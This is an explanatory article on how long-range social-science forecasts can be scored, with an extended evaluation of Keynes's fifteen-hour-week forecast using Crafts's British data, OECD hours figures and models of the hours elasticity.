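# Earlier social-science forecasts of distant societies and their track record

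## What is a social-science forecast of a distant society, and how can it be scored?

A social-science forecast of a distant society is a statement about how people will live, work or govern themselves decades from now, based on economics, demography, sociology or a computer model. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that the standard of life in progressive countries would rise four- to eightfold within a hundred years, and imagined a fifteen-hour working week. In their book *The Year 2000* and an essay for Daedalus' *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, thought it likely that the affluent countries would become post-industrial societies by 2000, with most people in services and knowledge occupations. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), written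 for the Club of Rome by Donella Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned that growth would reach its limits within a century if existing trends continued unchanged, and that population and industrial capacity would then probably decline suddenly.

Many of the dates in such works have passed or are close. Judging how good the forecasts were is still harder than looking up what happened, because much depends on what kind of statement the forecaster made.

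### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

A *long-range forecast* is a statement about conditions ten or more years ahead that someone can check against what happens. A *projection* is a calculation of what follows if stated assumptions hold, whether or not its author expects them to hold. Donald Schon, who wrote on technological forecasting in the same issue of Daedalus, gave as an example the projection that numerically controlled knitting machines would come into heavy use in the American clothing industry if the market for knitted goods kept growing at its current rate. If the market stalled and the machines were not adopted, a simple forecast of their spread would be wrong, but the projection would be untested because its assumption had not held.

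A projection can therefore miss because its assumptions don't come about, or because the model gives the wrong answer even though they do. Only the second kind of miss counts against the model. An evaluator can sometimes tell the two apart by running the model with the actual values of the assumptions and comparing the result with the actual outcome. According to the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, demographers publish high, medium and low projections that are meant to bracket the likely futures, and leave users to decide which assumptions are most likely. In practice, users tend to lose the distinction between a projection and a forecast. A planner who copies out the medium figure as the population of 2050, for example, has turned the demographers' projection into a forecast.

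A *scenario* is one coherent description of a possible future, usually one of several. Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, traces its use in planning to Kahn's work in the 1950s at RAND, the US Air Force's research organisation, where he laid out alternative sequences of events that might lead to nuclear war with the Soviet Union. Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, reviewed the definitions in the planning literature and found broad agreement that scenarios are plausible narratives prepared in sets, as alternatives to one another. The *Annex I Glossary* of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate-science panel, states that scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts. On that view, a scenario that doesn't happen is not an error, though a whole set can still fall short if none of its scenarios resembles what happens.

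Kahn and Wiener combined different forms of forecast. They began with what they called a *surprise-free projection*, in which current trends and expectations continue without major shocks. From it they built a "Standard World", then added eight variations. They remarked that thirty-three years without many political and technological surprises would be very surprising. An evaluator has to decide whether to hold them to the Standard World. It seems fair to do so only where they called a development likely rather than just exploring it.

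Forecasts also differ in the reasoning behind them. Some extrapolate a trend, for example by assuming that a quantity that has grown by 2 per cent a year will keep growing at that rate. A *theory-driven forecast* starts from a claimed causal mechanism and may well predict that a trend will change. Keynes did both. He expected incomes to keep compounding, but he derived the short working week from the claim that people who have satisfied their absolute needs will turn to other things. Meadows and colleagues defended the use of mechanisms by arguing that extrapolation works best for the very near future and for quantities that other trends hardly influence, and that neither condition holds for population or industry over a century. The argument is reasonable, but it does not show that a mechanism will do better, because a forecast based on a wrong theory can be further off than an extrapolation.

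### Why most long-range forecasts resist scoring

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), a report for the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), looked for a track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead. Muehlhauser reported that he could learn little of value from past forecasting exercises. Four of his reasons concern how people state and record forecasts, and the example of an invented sociologist writing in 1990 can illustrate each one.

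A forecast such as "By 2020, city life will be much lonelier" can't be scored, because it doesn't specify which cities it covers, how much is "much", or whether loneliness is a feeling or a living arrangement. Published forecasts are often just as vague. Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 forecast of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, with no level of accuracy given. Another from that year was for a central data storage facility with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Because what became the internet grew steadily, the decade in which that forecast came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

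So she tries again, writing, "In 2020, a fifth of adults in our cities will tell the national survey that they have no close friend." This is precise, but if the statistical office drops the question in 2004, there will be no answer to check it against. Long horizons make this problem more common, because agencies change what they measure. A real forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000. Researchers whom Muehlhauser commissioned to check it found two sources, but neither had figures for exactly that year, and the researchers had to do some guessing.

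Her third attempt relies on the census: "In 2020, between 30 and 34 per cent of households will consist of one person." She can now be right or wrong, but readers cannot tell how sure she is. If the true figure is 36 per cent, they won't know whether she had thought her range nearly certain or only slightly more likely than not. In the exercises that Muehlhauser examined, forecasters often didn't say how confident they were, and those who did tended to use words such as "possibly" and "likely", which different people take to mean very different probabilities.

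She adds "with 80 per cent confidence". The forecast might still have been easy. If the share of one-person households had stood at 32 per cent for decades, anybody could have made it. To judge its skill, we also need a *baseline forecast*, a simple rival prediction, such as constant growth, that it must beat. Muehlhauser suggests a straight-line continuation of the earlier trend, where the data exist, or a poll of broadly educated people taken when the forecasters did their work. An evaluator can reconstruct the trend line afterwards, but the poll has to be taken at the time.

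Random guessing is a cruder benchmark. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had the experts in his studies choose from fixed sets of outcomes. For example, a state's borders could expand, contract or stay the same, so a random guess would be right one time in three. Few older long-range forecasts are in a form that allows this comparison.

Muehlhauser also complained that hardly any of the exercises came with a plan to check the results. As far as he could tell, nobody involved in even the most high-profile studies ever did, so it is unclear how hard the forecasters were trying to be accurate. He added that where one method seemed to beat another, the lack of a randomised comparison made it hard to know why, and he doubted how far results from one kind of question apply to another.

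### Calibration and skill

An evaluator can measure *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and the share of predictions that come true, if there are enough forecasts with stated probabilities. Suppose a forecaster makes twenty predictions at 80 per cent confidence and twenty at 60 per cent. If she is perfectly calibrated, sixteen of the first group and twelve of the second will come true. If eleven and twelve come true instead, she is perfectly calibrated in the second group but overconfident by 25 percentage points in the first, where only 55 per cent of her predictions come true.

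A common summary measure squares each gap and averages over all the predictions. Here that gives (20 × 0.25² + 20 × 0²) ÷ 40, or about 0.03. Zero is perfect, and a score of 0.01 corresponds to a typical gap of about ten percentage points. The measure needs many predictions with probabilities attached, so it can hardly apply to Keynes, who made only a few and gave no probabilities. A good score also doesn't prove insight, because someone who repeatedly gives a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads is well calibrated without knowing anything of interest.

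*Skill* deals with that weakness by bringing in the baseline:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of the baseline)

A perfect forecast scores 1. A forecast no better than the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

In the sociologist's case, suppose one-person households made up 20 per cent of all households in 1970 and 26 per cent in 1990. A straight line through those points rises three points a decade and reaches 35 per cent in 2020. She expects high rents to slow the trend, so her central estimate is 32 per cent. If the census figure is 31, she is off by one point and the line by four, so her skill is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. If it is 34, she is off by two and the line by one, so her skill is 1 − 2/1 = −1. Both outcomes lie inside her range of 30 to 34, so a simple count of hits would credit her equally, even though the straight line was more accurate in the second case.

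Another advantage of the ratio is that skill is the same whether errors are expressed as a share of the level or of the change, because the baseline's error is scaled by the same factor. With an outcome of 31, her one-point error is 3 per cent of the level but 20 per cent of the change since 1990, so forecasters and critics can each choose the percentage that suits them. Skill does depend on the choice of baseline, however. She would score 0.8 against the assumption that nothing would change after 1990, which misses by five points.

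Kahn and Wiener provide an unusual real example because they published a figure to compare with their own. They wrote in Daedalus that a "naïve" continuation of trends would put world population in 2000 at about 7.2 billion, while their surprise-free figure was 6.4 billion. The actual number was a little over 6.1 billion, which gives them a skill of roughly three-quarters. One forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's ability, and population is among the easier things to forecast.

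### Forecasts as guides to choice

In "Can Social Predictions Be Evaluated?", his contribution to the Daedalus issue, the sociologist Fred Charles Iklé questioned the assumption behind all of this, that the purpose of a forecast is to come true. He pointed out that many trivial, useless or even harmful predictions come true, so verification alone cannot separate good predictions from bad ones. In a guessing game, it matters who turns out to be right and hardly matters what the guess is about. Nearly the reverse is true when people want guidance, because the choice of subject is then enormously important and an obvious prediction may be the most valuable one.

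Iklé called useful predictions *guiding predictions*. In his account, a guiding prediction for the year 2000 should compare the consequences of the courses of action open to us, rather than try to describe the world of 2000. It should leave out anything that will affect us equally whatever we do. If the climate is going to warm and nobody can prevent it, the predictor should work out what the various remedies would achieve. One set of predictions is then better than another if following it leads to a future we like more than the one we would have had by following the other.

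He immediately saw that this test works only in hindsight, and often not even then. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between Ford and Chrysler shares can look up both prices later, but someone who chooses between a Ford and a Chrysler car this way will never know how the other would have run. Forecasts of a society under different policies have the same problem as the choice of car. Suppose the invented sociologist had told her government to expect 31 per cent one-person households under existing policy and 37 per cent if it subsidised small flats. If the government pays the subsidy, only the 37 per cent forecast can be checked against a census, although her advice depended on the difference between the two figures.

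Iklé's criterion is better for explaining what forecasts are for than for scoring them. Read loosely, it would excuse almost any failed forecast that had been helpful. But Iklé himself wrote that accuracy does matter for guidance, however hard it is to judge. A comparison of policies is useful only if its conditional predictions are roughly right, so checking the predictions for the policy a society actually adopts is a fair but partial test of the method.

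His essay also notes that predictors choose their topics from the worries of the recent past. Their forecasts can therefore all be accurate and still leave out what mattered most, a fault that no score will show. By his account, the agenda of the Commission on the Year 2000, the group of scholars whose papers filled the issue, was almost identical to that of President Johnson's "Great Society" programme of the year before. Values also shift, so people may lose interest in a trend that developed exactly as predicted. He suggested that by 2000 a new exploit in space might attract no more notice than a new dam in Oklahoma.

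### Predictions that change the outcome

People hear forecasts and respond to them, which can help cause the predicted event (a *self-fulfilling* prediction) or help prevent it (a *self-defeating* one). For example, talk of a district's decline can be self-fulfilling if it persuades families to move away.

In principle the forecaster can allow for this. Iklé cites the economist Herbert Simon, who showed how to do so for elections. Suppose that a candidate would win 55 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and that for every point by which a published forecast exceeds 50, a fifth of a point of the vote moves to the underdog. A pollster who publishes 55 will see a result of 54. To be right, she needs a number *p* that survives its own publication:

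p = 55 − 0.2 × (p − 50)

The solution is about 54.2. If a forecaster publishes that figure, the voters' reaction brings the result to 54.2. But Iklé noted that predictors often lack the data on how people will react. It is hard to see where such data would come from for a forecast thirty or a hundred years ahead.

Warnings are even harder to score, because the person who issues one hopes to be wrong. Meadows and colleagues told the Club of Rome that the sooner people began to work towards a stable state, the better their chances of reaching it. If no collapse comes, the world may have listened or the model may have been wrong, and we can't tell which from the outcome alone. Scoring every predicted disaster that didn't happen as an error would penalize the most effective warnings, but scoring each one as a successful warning would make it impossible for any warning of disaster to fail.

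An evaluator can score such a warning by checking the condition attached to it. The central computer run in *The Limits to Growth* assumes no great change in human values or in the way the world's population and economy had worked for the previous hundred years. The evaluator can check whether societies made relevant changes that were large enough and early enough to matter. If they did not, and growth still continues past the point where it stops in the model, the warning was wrong.

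Uncertain timing complicates even this. Meadows and colleagues called the exact dates in that run "not meaningful", and compared themselves to someone who throws a ball into the air and knows that it will come down but not how high it will go. Continued growth would therefore not by itself refute their forecast. But the mechanism can be checked decades before any collapse is due. In the central run, industry declines because mines run down and obtaining resources takes an ever larger share of capital, and economists can look for that rising share in the data.

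## How did Keynes arrive at a fifteen-hour week, and how close has the world come?

Keynes's forecast is easier to check than most because he gave a date, a range for incomes and a number of hours. He first delivered *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* as a talk in 1928 to several small societies, including the Essay Society of Winchester College, a boys' school. According to Pecchi and Piga in *Revisiting Keynes*, a 2008 collection of economists' replies to the essay, he rewrote it for a lecture in Madrid in June 1930. He added a reference to the slump but kept his optimism about the long run.

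### The argument of the essay

Keynes thought that in the four thousand years before 1700 the average person's standard of living had never more than doubled between one period and another, because there were few important inventions and capital failed to accumulate. Then both increased, and living standards in Europe and the United States rose about fourfold. To illustrate compound growth, he used the treasure that Francis Drake brought home from Spain in 1580. Queen Elizabeth invested about £40,000 of it, which Keynes calculated would have grown at 3¼ per cent a year to £4 billion by 1930, roughly the value of all Britain's foreign investments.

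Looking ahead, he supposed that capital might grow by 2 per cent a year, which multiplies it a little over seven times in a century, and judged that technical efficiency in Europe was rising by more than 1 per cent a year. He did not show how the two combine to give his four- to eightfold rise in the standard of life. The growth rates that such a rise requires are

4^(1/100) − 1 ≈ 1.4 per cent a year

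8^(1/100) − 1 ≈ 2.1 per cent a year

so a difference of only 0.7 percentage points a year separates the bottom of his range from the top.

Keynes next distinguished two kinds of needs in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*: *absolute* needs, which we feel whatever the situation of other people, and *relative* needs, which we feel only because satisfying them makes us feel superior to others. He granted that relative needs may be insatiable, but he expected people to satisfy their absolute needs fairly soon, in the sense that they would then prefer to spend their energies on non-economic purposes. He offered no evidence for this and named no income at which it would happen. His forecast of hours depends on it, because people might otherwise keep working as long and buy more goods as their incomes grew.

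Keynes concluded that the "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, might be solved or within sight of solution in a hundred years, assuming no major wars or population growth.

Keynes based the fifteen hours on how much work people would need to be content, not on how much a rich economy would still need. He thought "the old Adam" in us would want some work for many ages to come, so society would share out the remaining work as widely as possible, and three hours a day would be enough for most people. He wrote only that working hours this short "may put off the problem" of how to fill one's leisure "for a great while". That is much weaker than the "I would predict" he used for the standard of life. The Roots of Progress' *Why didn't we get the four-hour workday?* notes that people generally misquote the prediction, and that others, including the engineers Charles Steinmetz and Buckminster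 Fuller, made similar ones.

Keynes doesn't seem to have checked whether a fifteen-hour week was compatible with his forecast that people would be four to eight times better off. British workers averaged about 46.5 hours a week in 1931. For people to have four to eight times as many goods while working fifteen hours, output per hour would have to rise 12- to 25-fold, or by 2.5 to 3.3 per cent a year, if the share of people at work stayed the same. That is much faster than the growth in technical efficiency he cited, which was 1 per cent or more a year. The required growth is smaller if he counted the extra leisure as part of being "better off".

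### Britain's score after eighty years

In *The 15-Hour Week*, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2021) compared Keynes's forecast with British figures for 1931 to 2011. He took a fifteen-hour week to mean 780 hours a year.

| | 1931 | 2011 | Keynes, for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP per person (1931 = 100) | 100 | 515 | 400–800 |
| Hours of paid work per worker per year | 2,417 | 1,641 | 780 |
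| Waking hours per week outside paid work | 65.5 | 80.4 | 97 |

Keynes forecast income well. Output per person grew about 5.15-fold in eighty years, or 2.1 per cent a year, which is close to the top of his range. Starting from a base year in the Depression slightly overstates the growth, although Crafts used five-year averages. Consumption per person, which is closer to what most people mean by a standard of living, grew 4.7-fold.

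Other rich countries mostly grew faster. In Pecchi and Piga's collection, the economist Fabrizio Zilibotti put average growth per head in the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, at over 4 per cent a year from 1950 to 1970 and 2.3 per cent from 1970 to 2000. Those rates imply a more than fourfold rise in fifty years. For the United States, Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, found output per head on track to be eight times its 1929 level by 2029. American median family income has grown more slowly. Friedman calculated that a century of growth at its 1947–2012 rate would multiply it by just over 3.5, or by 4.6 after adjusting for smaller families.

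Keynes did much worse on hours. British working hours fell by about a third, whereas he had implied a fall of two-thirds. With eight hours a night set aside for sleep, weekly time outside paid work rose by 22.7 per cent, compared with the 48.1 per cent that a fifteen-hour week would have brought. Comparing a figure for 2011 with a forecast for 2030 is a little unfair, but hours had fallen too slowly even for 2011. A straight-line fall towards 780 hours a year would have brought them to about 1,100 by then.

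The failure of Keynes's conditions doesn't excuse the miss either. He assumed there would be no important wars or population growth, but the Second World War followed, and world population roughly tripled between 1930 and 2000. However, he attached those conditions to the claim that we would become rich enough to stop worrying about subsistence, and the progressive countries became that rich anyway. The forecast failed because people in those countries didn't then reduce their working hours as much as he expected.

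Britons could have worked a fifteen-hour week in 2011 if they had accepted a lower GDP per person. If they had worked 780 hours each that year, with the same output per hour and the same share of people in work, GDP per person would have been about 2.4 times its 1931 level, roughly where it stood in 1971.

### Was he only continuing a trend?

Friedman calls the forecast perhaps too optimistic but roughly consistent with the previous hundred years. The average full-time week in the United States fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930. It kept falling at nearly the same rate until 1970, when it was just under 39 hours, but had barely changed by 2012, when it was 38.5.

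The forecast's consistency with past trends depends on which trend one extends and how. The table shows three series extended to 2030, first by subtracting the same number of hours each year, then by reducing hours by the same percentage each year.

| Earlier trend | Week in 2030, straight line | Week in 2030, constant percentage |
|---|---|---|
| US full-time week, 1830–1930 (Friedman) | 25 hours | 32 hours |
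| British annual hours, 1881–1931 (Crafts) | 24 hours | 30 hours |
| Hours in Europe and the US, 1870–1930, down almost 30 per cent (Pecchi and Piga) | 13–15 hours | 26 hours |

Only one of the six extrapolations gives a figure close to Keynes's. It is a straight line through the period that ended with the steepest fall in hours, since most of the drop after 1870 came in the first three decades of the twentieth century. Someone writing in 1930 might well have had that stretch in mind. But the same line reaches zero hours in the 2070s, which is a reason to distrust it. Keynes's forecast was some ten hours or more below the other five because of his theory of satisfied needs.

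A forecast's skill is how far it beats a simple rival. Continuing the British trend of 1881–1931 in a straight line would have given 1,494 hours a year in 2011, an error of about 150. The straight path to Keynes's 780 hours is out by more than 530, so his skill against that baseline is about −2.6. Against the assumption that hours would not change at all, it is about 0.3. Keynes was right that hours would fall a long way, but extending the earlier trend would have predicted the size of the fall more accurately.

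### Leisure over a lifetime

Crafts nevertheless argues that Keynes underestimated the growth of free time. The weekly comparison leaves out retirement, which was short in 1931 and is now long. So he calculated how many waking hours outside paid work a 20-year-old man could expect in the rest of his life:

hours outside paid work = 5,844 × L − (L − R) × H

Here 5,844 is the number of waking hours in a year, L is the man's remaining years of life, R his expected years of retirement and H the annual hours of work. To estimate R, Crafts took each age from 50 to 89, worked out the chance that the man would live to that age, still be in the labour force and then retire, multiplied it by the years he could expect to have left, and added up the results. The two dates compare as follows:

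1931: 5,844 × 47.1 − (47.1 − 4.66) × 2,417 ≈ 172,700 hours

2011: 5,844 × 59.4 − (59.4 − 16.37) × 1,641 ≈ 276,500 hours

The increase is 60.1 per cent. The expected number of working years hardly changed, at 42 and 43. Nearly all of the additional twelve years of life went into retirement.

Keynes made no lifetime forecast, so Crafts constructed one for him. He assumed that Keynes would have shared the expectations of 1930s demographers, who thought that mortality below the age of 70 would improve for another thirty years and then stop improving. The resulting mortality rates are close to those in the actual British life table of 1961. Crafts also assumed a working year of 780 hours, with the same shares of men in the labour force as in 1931 up to the age of 65, when everyone would retire. On those assumptions free time rises by 50.7 per cent, or by 53.1 per cent if everyone retires at 60.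 The actual rise was larger than either figure.

The calculation is a useful corrective, but I would not count it as a success for Keynes, or even as clear evidence that he was too cautious, because 69 per cent of the additional hours come from living longer and only the rest from doing less paid work. On the same figures, lifetime hours of work fell by 31 per cent, against 61 per cent in Crafts's version of the forecast. Zilibotti found something similar using rougher assumptions. On his reconstruction of Keynes, people would work for 7.6 per cent of their waking lives from the age of fifteen. He put the actual share in 2000 at 14.4 per cent for a thirty-hour week, as in Europe, and 18.3 per cent for an American week of thirty-eight.

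Crafts also used the death and retirement rates of each date as if they would never change, which understates how much retirement the young men of 1931 could expect. At the rates they lived through, it was nearly ten years, so the gain by 2011 was about eight years rather than twelve.

Two-thirds of the additional leisure hours fall in retirement, and Robert and Edward Skidelsky have objected that people may be less able to enjoy leisure by then. If retirement hours count half, the actual increase drops to 44 per cent, which is below the 51 per cent in the version of Keynes's forecast with retirement at 65 and level with the version with retirement at 60. Crafts's figures imply that the actual increase matches or exceeds the version with retirement at 65 only if a retirement hour is worth at least 70 per cent of an earlier one. Crafts thinks that old people do enjoy their time, and cites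 British surveys from 2011–15 in which people of 65, 70 and 85 reported more satisfaction with life than people at any age between 20 and 65.

Crafts's own revision of the paper, published in *Economica* as *The 15‐Hour Week* (2022), does more damage to the claim. The first version combined men's lifespans with the average hours of all workers, including the many women who work part-time. The revision uses only men's hours, which fell from 2,500 to 1,840 a year. This reduces the weekly gain to 19.9 per cent, against 51.8 per cent for Keynes. The lifetime gain is still larger than Keynes's, at 58.4 per cent against 53.0.

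But when he separated leisure from housework, the result reversed. Expected lifetime leisure rose by 42.4 per cent, against the 56.5 per cent that he thinks Keynes would have forecast. Men's housework had more than tripled as married women took paid jobs, which Keynes is unlikely to have foreseen. The housework figure for 1931 is an educated guess, half the level that time diaries recorded in the 1970s, but leisure also fell short of the forecast when Crafts tried a quarter and three-quarters. Since Keynes was worried about leisure, this seems the fairest of the lifetime comparisons.

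### The latest figures

Britain would miss the lower end of Keynes's income range only if GDP per person fell more than a fifth below its 2011 level. Reaching the upper end would have required growth of 2.2 per cent a year from 2011 to 2031, and actual growth has been well below that. Germany, which has some of the shortest working hours in the world, has also been growing slowly. Destatis (2026), the German statistical office, put growth of the whole economy in 2025 at 0.2 per cent, after two years of recession.

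*Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), compiled from OECD data by the Japanese research institute JILPT, runs to 2024.

| Annual hours per worker | 1995 | 2010 | 2024 | 2024, per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1,586 | 1,492 | 1,512 | 29.1 |
| United States | 1,886 | 1,810 | 1,796 | 34.5 |
| Germany | 1,529 | 1,425 | 1,331 | 25.6 |

The last column spreads the year's work over all 52 weeks, including holidays. According to the notes to the OECD's *Hours worked*, the data are suitable for comparisons over time but not for comparing levels between countries, because national methods differ. The British figures are also about 150 hours lower than those Crafts used, so they can't simply extend his series, but they do show that the decline in Britain has stopped. The Office for National Statistics' own weekly measure was 31.8 hours in January 2026,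 compared with an average of 32.15 since 1992, according to Trading Economics' *Average Weekly Hours*.

Germany is the closest of the three to a fifteen-hour week, partly because so many Germans work part-time. The part-time share reached a record 39.9 per cent in 2025 (osna.fm, *Germany's Part‑Time Employment Hits Record 39.9% in 2025, While Full‑Time Jobs Shrink*), while average annual hours barely moved, at 1,332. If hours kept falling at their average pace since 1995, they would reach Keynes's 780 a year in about 2105.

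## Why have working hours fallen less than Keynes expected?

Keynes assumed that people would naturally work less as their incomes rose. But higher pay also gives people a reason to work longer, so the change in hours depends on which effect is stronger.

If a printer's pay doubles from £10 to £20 an hour, she can work 20 hours a week instead of 40 and still buy everything she bought before. Being richer, she will probably want more free time, as she wants more of most good things (the *income effect*). But an hour off now costs her £20 in lost pay rather than £10, which gives her a reason to take less time off (the *substitution effect*). Keynes considered only the income effect. In Pecchi and Piga's collection, the economists Gary Becker and Luis Rayo point out that Lionel Robbins published a classic article on the conflict between the two effects in 1930, the same year as Keynes's essay.

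Becker and Rayo suspect that the example of English gentlemen of the time misled Keynes. These men lived on income from land and investments, so growing richer did not increase the pay they lost by taking time off. Most people in rich countries work for their incomes, so higher wages let them afford more time off but also increase the pay they lose by taking it. Becker and Rayo see a modern parallel in the citizens of Gulf states such as Qatar and Kuwait, who live largely on oil revenue and are said to work three or four hours a day. That figure is hearsay, but it is close to Keynes's forecast.

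### The hours elasticity

The *hours elasticity* is the percentage change in hours worked for each 1 per cent rise in output or pay per hour. Boppart and Krusell (2016), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, used a simple model to show how it depends on people's tastes. In slightly different notation, a worker who consumes an amount c and works h hours has a level of satisfaction equal to

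c^(1−σ) ÷ (1−σ) − ψ × h^(1+φ) ÷ (1+φ)

Here σ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, φ how quickly extra hours become more unpleasant, and ψ how unpleasant work is in general. The worker stops when the goods that another hour would buy are worth just as much to him as the effort costs. At an hourly wage of w, that point is where

w × c^(−σ) = ψ × h^φ

If he spends everything he earns, c equals w × h. Substituting this into the equation gives

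w^(1−σ) = ψ × h^(σ+φ)

hours elasticity = (1 − σ) ÷ (σ + φ)

The effect of higher pay on hours depends on σ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. When σ is 1, the income and substitution effects cancel, and hours stay the same as pay rises. Standard models of economic growth assume this, largely because hours per adult in the United States showed no trend after the Second World War. When σ is above 1, the income effect is stronger and hours fall as pay rises. Keynes's claim that people would soon satisfy their absolute needs implies a high σ. In the extreme case, the elasticity of hours with respect to pay approaches −1, and people take the whole gain in productivity as free time.

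Boppart and Krusell regard the post-war United States as an exception to the long-run fall in working hours. Across 25 countries, hours per head fell by a little under half a per cent a year between 1870 and 1998. They calculated an elasticity of hours with respect to productivity of about −0.2, using rough averages of 0.4 per cent a year for the fall in hours and 2 per cent a year for productivity growth.

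Crafts's British figures allow a separate check, though he did not make this calculation himself. If the employed share of the population stayed constant between 1931 and 2011, the rise in GDP per person and the fall in annual hours mean that output per hour rose by a factor of

5.15 × 2,417 ÷ 1,641 ≈ 7.6

For changes this large, the elasticity is the ratio of the logarithms:

ln(1,641 ÷ 2,417) ÷ ln(7.6) ≈ −0.39 ÷ 2.03 ≈ −0.19

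Britons took about a fifth of the gain in productivity as free time and the rest as income. The assumption about employment has little effect on this result. If the employed share had risen by a tenth, the elasticity would be −0.20. The table repeats the calculation for Keynes's forecast and for shorter periods.

| | Output per hour multiplied by | Hours multiplied by | Hours elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
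| Britain, 1931–2011 | 7.6 | 0.68 | −0.19 |
| Keynes, income up fourfold | 12.4 | 0.32 | −0.45 |
| Keynes, income up eightfold | 24.8 | 0.32 | −0.35 |
| Britain, 1881–1931 | 1.6 | 0.81 | −0.45 |
| Britain, 1931–1971 | 3.3 | 0.76 | −0.24 |
| Britain, 1971–2011 | 2.3 | 0.90 | −0.13 |

Keynes's numbers thus imply that people would take 35 to 45 per cent of the gain as free time. In the model, the difference between his forecast and what happened can be described as a difference in taste. If φ is 1, the observed elasticity means that each time consumption doubles, an extra pound is worth 36 per cent of what it was worth before. For Keynes to be right, it would have had to be worth only 16 to 24 per cent.

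At the observed elasticity, hours would not fall to Keynes's 780 a year until output per hour reached about 370 times its 1931 level. People would then be about 120 times as rich as in 1931. At the pace of 1931–2011, this would happen in about 2165. The multiple is sensitive to the elasticity, falling to 290 at −0.20, but any value near the observed one puts the fifteen-hour week far beyond 2030.

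The fourth row is more favourable to Keynes. In the fifty years before he wrote, Britons took as large a share of their productivity gains in free time as his forecast required. But nearly all of the fall in hours came between 1911 and 1921, when many British industries adopted the eight-hour day. Annual hours dropped by 18 per cent in that decade, even though GDP per person was lower at the end of it than at the beginning. From 1881 to 1911 the elasticity was only about −0.09. A forecaster who treated the fall over the whole period as a steady response to rising incomes would have greatly overestimated how much further growth would reduce hours.

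### Status, quality and new goods

An elasticity measures how people responded to higher productivity but doesn't explain why. In a 2024 reappraisal of *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Jörg Bibow sorted other economists' explanations into four groups: insatiable relative needs, the pleasures of work, inequality, and the continuing benefits of capitalism and entrepreneurship. Holt (2024), in *A reappraisal of Keynes's “Economic possibilities for our grandchildren”*, a summary for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, expanded the list to six, adding, for example, that people's hobbies may cost more than the contemplation and conversation Keynes had in mind.

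Keynes gave little weight to relative needs, the wish to feel superior to others. In the Pecchi and Piga volume, Robert Frank agrees that few people consciously want to outdo their neighbours, but he thinks Keynes was wrong to suppose that comparison matters only to those who do. Frank describes an acquaintance who bought a Lexus and neither knew nor cared what his colleagues drove. The man wanted quality, but he judged it by the cars around him. A five-year-old Saab that seemed ordinary to him would have astonished a driver in 1935. If standards rise with incomes in this way, people can keep wanting better things without envy.

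Becker and Rayo add that people also measure their consumption against their own past, so the pleasure of an improvement wears off. They find it odd that Keynes, who had seen the arrival of cars, aeroplanes and radio, paid so little attention to goods not yet invented. Medical treatment is their best example, because the desire for a longer and healthier life has no obvious limit. Some new goods also become hard to refuse. Friedman notes that nearly half of American households had a telephone in 1930, and anyone without one today is cut off from how everybody else communicates.

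All of these accounts predict that people will keep wanting more, so we can't distinguish them using figures on hours and pay. Frank himself says that a mathematical model of the taste for quality would be essentially identical to a model of the wish to outdo one's friends. Friedman found a way to test the idea that a growing variety of goods keeps people at work. The American workweek stopped falling around 1970 in his data, so variety would have had to start growing faster at about that time, and he knew of nobody who had made that case. This is a good objection to variety as an explanation of the halt, but new goods could still have slowed the fall throughout the century.

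### More enjoyable work

In 1870, farmers and farm labourers made up almost half of the American workforce, and professionals and managers less than 5 per cent. By the time Friedman wrote, farming employed barely 1 per cent, while professionals and managers made up more than a third. Work has on the whole become safer and less exhausting. *The Decline of Drudgery and the Paradox of Hard Work* (Epstein and Kimball, 2021) shows that if jobs keep becoming more pleasant, hours can stay roughly constant even though the income effect is stronger than the substitution effect. In the model above, this is a falling ψ that offsets a high σ. Keynes could then have been right that needs would be satisfied, and mistaken only about how pleasant work would become.

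Data on hours and pay can't settle this either, because a falling ψ and a low σ produce the same figures. Timing again helps somewhat. Friedman argues that the move from farms and dangerous factories to offices was well under way before 1970, while hours were still falling.

Richard Freeman, a labour economist who also wrote for the Pecchi and Piga collection, cites surveys in which unemployment is among the main causes of unhappiness and matters more than income. He adds that 40 to 60 per cent of American workers have dated someone from their office. These findings are evidence that people value having a job, which a fifteen-hour week would still give them. The length of the week depends on whether they enjoy the last few hours of work, and Freeman accepts that people stop working at the point where they prefer leisure.

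### Unequal gains

Friedman's own explanation is that most families' incomes grew much less than the average. Real median family income in the United States grew by 2.8 per cent a year from 1947 to 1973, but by only 0.3 per cent a year from 1973 to 2012. In 2013 prices, the hourly pay of non-supervisory workers outside farming rose from $12.27 in 1947 to $21.23 in 1973, then fell to $20.13 by 2013. With an hours elasticity of −0.19, this fall would lengthen the workweek by about 1 per cent. The simple model is therefore roughly consistent with the actual workweek, which stopped shrinking in the 1970s.

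Friedman recognised that family incomes still grew a little, and that people should therefore have worked somewhat less under the standard theory. To explain why the working week stopped getting shorter altogether, he cited habit, social comparison and goods such as the telephone.

Unequal gains explain only part of Keynes's error. The American work week fell by about eight hours between 1930 and 1970, when most families were doing well. If it had kept falling at that pace, it would reach 27 hours in 2030 if the pace is measured in hours, or 30 if it is measured in percentages. The halt after 1970 can therefore account for at most about half of the gap between the 38.5-hour week of 2012 and the 15 hours Keynes predicted.

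Whether American working hours stopped falling also depends on the data used. In Boppart and Krusell's series for workers in non-farm establishments, the working week shortened by about 0.2 per cent a year from 1970 to 2015, compared with 0.3 per cent a year over the whole period since 1830. Hours per adult stayed flat, which they attribute to a larger share of adults, especially women, doing paid work.

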